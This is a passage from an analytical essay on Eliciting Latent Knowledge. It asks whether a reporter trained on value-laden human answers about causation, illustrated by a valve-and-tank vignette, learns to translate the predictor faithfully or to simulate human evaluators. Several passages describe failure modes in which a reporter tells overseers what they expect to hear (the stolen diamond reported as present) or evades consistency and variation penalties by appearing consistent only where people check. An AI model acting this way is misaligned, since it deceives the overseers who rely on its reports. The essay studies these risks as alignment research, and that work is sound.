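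The ordinary answer may be more useful to the factory's manager, who wants to know whose conduct to change, but only if the rule exists to stop both teams from opening their valves at once. If the rule exists only because Karl's team has used up its water allowance, then on a day when both teams had some allowance left, both could open their valves without breaking the rule, and the tank would burst again.

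### What a direct translator would say about Petra

*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's. The direct translator and the human simulator fill in the human's picture of events differently. As Christiano and colleagues describe it, each then answers from whichever parts of that picture a person would use. So the translator would have more information about the tank than a person does, but it would use the word "cause" in the same way. If the ordinary concept of cause contains values, the translator's answers will depend on them too.

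A rule is a fact the predictor can represent, like the position of a valve. Valence is harder to translate, because the predictor can represent that people think an act is bad but may have nothing that corresponds to the badness itself. The translator would have to use somebody's opinion. Christiano and colleagues admit they have no precise way to specify what the mapping should be.

On the competence account, the translator should say that Petra did not cause the burst when the rules forbid Karl, and that she did when they forbid her. Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if the system considers it the most probable, given its own model of the world. By this definition, an honest reporter would give the same answers if "cause" has its ordinary meaning. Their proofs assume that people and the system share a list of variables and that every question clearly refers to one of those variables.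 This leaves open what honesty requires when people disagree about what "cause" refers to.

If the bias account is right, the correct translation is value-free and the training answers contain mistakes. People make these mistakes when they want to blame someone, and a capable reporter could learn that pattern. Friedl and colleagues prove that the best-performing reporter in this situation simulates its evaluator. The problem might then spread to other subjects. If one reporter handles every question, training on mistaken answers about who caused an accident would favour a simulator, which would also say that a stolen diamond is still in the vault.

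That is not inevitable. Training might produce a reporter that translates accurately where people are accurate and copies their mistakes elsewhere. Developers could also train separate reporters for different kinds of question, an idea that Christiano and colleagues considered for another reason. And the proof applies only to a reporter that performs optimally under all conditions, which no real system does. Still, anyone who accepts the bias account has good reason to keep questions about cause and intention out of the training data.

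The pragmatic account implies that people know how much the burst depended on Petra's valve and say "no" to avoid accusing her. Training rewards the answers people give, so the reporter would learn to say "no" too. Another worker might understand the answer as it was meant, but an engineer who found it in a log a year later probably wouldn't.

Finally, people may have inferred a non-moral fact. They might suppose that Karl was in a hurry, since he ignored the rule, and that he opened his valve further than Petra opened hers. A direct translator would not need to guess, because the predictor represents how far each valve was open. If the valves were equally open, it would treat Karl and Petra alike. A human simulator would repeat the guess even when the predictor's information contradicted it.

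### Whether the diamond is safe from all this

None of these worries seems to affect the question Christiano and colleagues care about most, which is whether a diamond is on its pedestal. The answer doesn't depend on who moved the diamond or whether they had permission. In support of this, the rule hardly affected people's answers about whether Professor Smith took a pen. A reporter trained only on such questions would have little opportunity to learn people's values.

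Christiano and colleagues also think that narrow questions may be enough to use a powerful AI safely. Someone could ask about possible versions of herself a day from now, for example whether each has eaten and is unharmed. She could then choose the version she most trusts and let that version make the harder decisions. This plan depends on people's values, but they apply them openly when they choose whom to trust, so the values need not be hidden in the reporter's answers.

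The objection succeeds for the location of the diamond, but the wording of a question can easily make its answer depend on norms. The answer to "Is the camera showing what is really in the room?" is the same whoever turned the camera, but the answer to "Has anyone tampered with the camera?" depends on who turned it, because a technician with permission to turn it has not tampered with it.

Christiano and colleagues argue that if it is ever unclear whether people are "alive, healthy, happy", something has already gone wrong. Whether someone is alive is about as clear as whether a diamond is in a room, but people's values affected how happy they thought Maria was. A similar problem would arise if someone asked whether her future self was still who she really is.

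The inheritance argument therefore applies mainly to questions about responsibility, character and the quality of someone's life. People tend to ask these questions after an accident or a crime. The vault's owner would first want to know whether the diamond was gone, and then whether a guard had let the thief in on purpose.

### Narrower questions, fixed definitions and reversed cases

One possible remedy, based on the table of questions about Petra, is to ask about dependence, foresight, desire and rule-breaking instead of asking whether she caused the burst. The engineer would learn from the answers that both valves mattered, and the manager would learn that only Karl broke a rule.

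Values affect answers to some of the narrower questions too, since people's answers about the chairman's desire and knowledge also varied with whether the outcome was good or bad. The question about dependence is safer because it specifies which alternative to consider, but it can mislead in another way. If either valve alone had been enough to burst the tank, the burst would not have depended on Petra's valve or on Karl's. Someone who asked only about dependence might decide that neither valve mattered. They could correct this by asking whether Petra's valve would have burst the tank by itself, but they might not think to ask.

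It can also be difficult to derive an overall judgment from narrow answers. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people label the same objects differently when they answer a factual question and when they judge whether something breaks a rule. Encouragingly, this suggests that people can keep description and judgment apart to some extent. But models trained on the factual labels made notable errors when researchers used them to judge violations. One task was to decide whether clothing broke a dress code. According to Community Jameel's *Algorithms are making important decisions. What could possibly go wrong?*, models trained on descriptive labels found more violations than models trained on people's own judgments of violations.

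A manager who combined the reporter's narrow answers by formula could make the same kind of error. The formula could plausibly count Karl as the cause, because the burst depended on his valve and he broke a rule, but it would also condemn people nobody would think of blaming. It would be safer to report the narrow answers unchanged and, if the manager also wants the ordinary judgment, to present it as a prediction of what people would say.

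A second remedy is to keep the word but define it precisely. Developers could specify that "Petra caused the burst" means only that the tank would not have burst without her action. Anyone could then check an answer against the definition, much as the experts checked the benchmark's questions about necessary causes. But the people who supply the training answers might go back to using the ordinary meaning, and users who never saw the definition would misunderstand the reporter.

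The definition also conflicts with one of Christiano and colleagues' criteria. They say an AI understands a question if it can predict what people would say about almost any hypothetical case that helps to clarify the words. By that standard, ordinary usage determines what the words mean, and a stipulated definition overrides it.

Developers could also ask each question twice, reversing the valence the second time. If the reporter classifies Petra as a cause when the rules forbid her action but not when they forbid Karl's, its answer depends on the rule. The vignette experiments use this method, and it should work well for detecting the effect in invented cases.

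With real events, it is hard to reverse only the rule. If the rules had forbidden Petra, she might have stayed at home, and the predictor's output would reflect that. The developers would have to tell the reporter to assume that she opened the valve anyway, which makes her more defiant than the real Petra. The test also doesn't show which answer is wrong, or whether either is.

Penalising the reporter for the difference would train it to misuse the word "cause" if the competence account is right. On the bias account the penalty could help, though the reporter might avoid it by calling everybody a cause, or by learning to look consistent only in the ways that people check. Christiano and colleagues raise this second objection to their own proposal to penalise a reporter whose answers are inconsistent across similar cases.

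Proposals by other researchers met similar difficulties. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses the 197 training methods the organisation received after inviting submissions. One group of methods rewarded reporters whose answers varied with the predictor's internal state. This should favour a translator, because a simulator gives the same answer about a safe diamond and a stolen one if the videos are identical. But a simulator could earn the reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to vary its answers.

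Another proposal penalised reporters whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little. Whether this would help with the valve story depends on whether a change in a rule counts as a small change, since changing the rule reverses people's answer but leaves the tank and the valves exactly as they were. The Alignment Research Center objected that a predictor might represent the world in sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely alters the text but greatly changes what it describes. "Karl may open the valve" and "Karl may not open the valve" differ in this way.

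### Reporters trained by people with different values

Christiano and colleagues assume in most of their analysis that everyone who supplies training answers has the same model of the world. They recognise that people know different things, and suggest that each person could answer questions about the cases they understand. A software expert could say whether someone had hacked the camera, and a jeweller could say whether the diamond was real. This works because each could in principle learn what the other knows.

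Differences in values are harder to divide up. Suppose Karl's workmates think the rule against opening his valve is unfair and his managers think it is sensible, though both groups understand the tank perfectly. The managers may say Karl caused the burst and Petra didn't, while the workmates say both did. A reporter trained by the managers could then disagree with one trained by the workmates about what happened, even if both drew on the same predictor. Such differences could be large, as they were between liberals and conservatives in the experiments on the true self.

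Taking the majority's answer would produce a single reporter, but one that answers according to the larger group's values. The more forgiving score would not resolve the disagreement either, because one group may think an answer is unambiguously wrong when the other thinks it is obviously right. If developers left out every question on which the groups disagree, they would have no direct evidence about how the reporter answers those questions, and people would probably still ask them.

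To get beyond the limits of the people who supply the answers, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a newer method, which trains a model under many levels of oversight, from poor to good, and then asks it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. For the diamond, we know roughly what "ideal" means, because an evaluator who sees more of the vault can better tell what is in it. Karl's managers and workmates can't be ranked in that way. An ideal evaluator would presumably ignore the rule on the bias account, but on the competence account the evaluator would need some view of the rule, which perfect knowledge of the tank would not supply.

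The reporter could instead state whose standards it is using. Karl's workmates could accept the statement "By the factory's rules, Karl caused the burst" and still think the rules unfair. This works for the valves because the factory has written its rules down. It would be much harder for the chairman or for Maria, where the standards are whatever the people who answered thought about the environment or a good life, and nobody has a complete list of those views.
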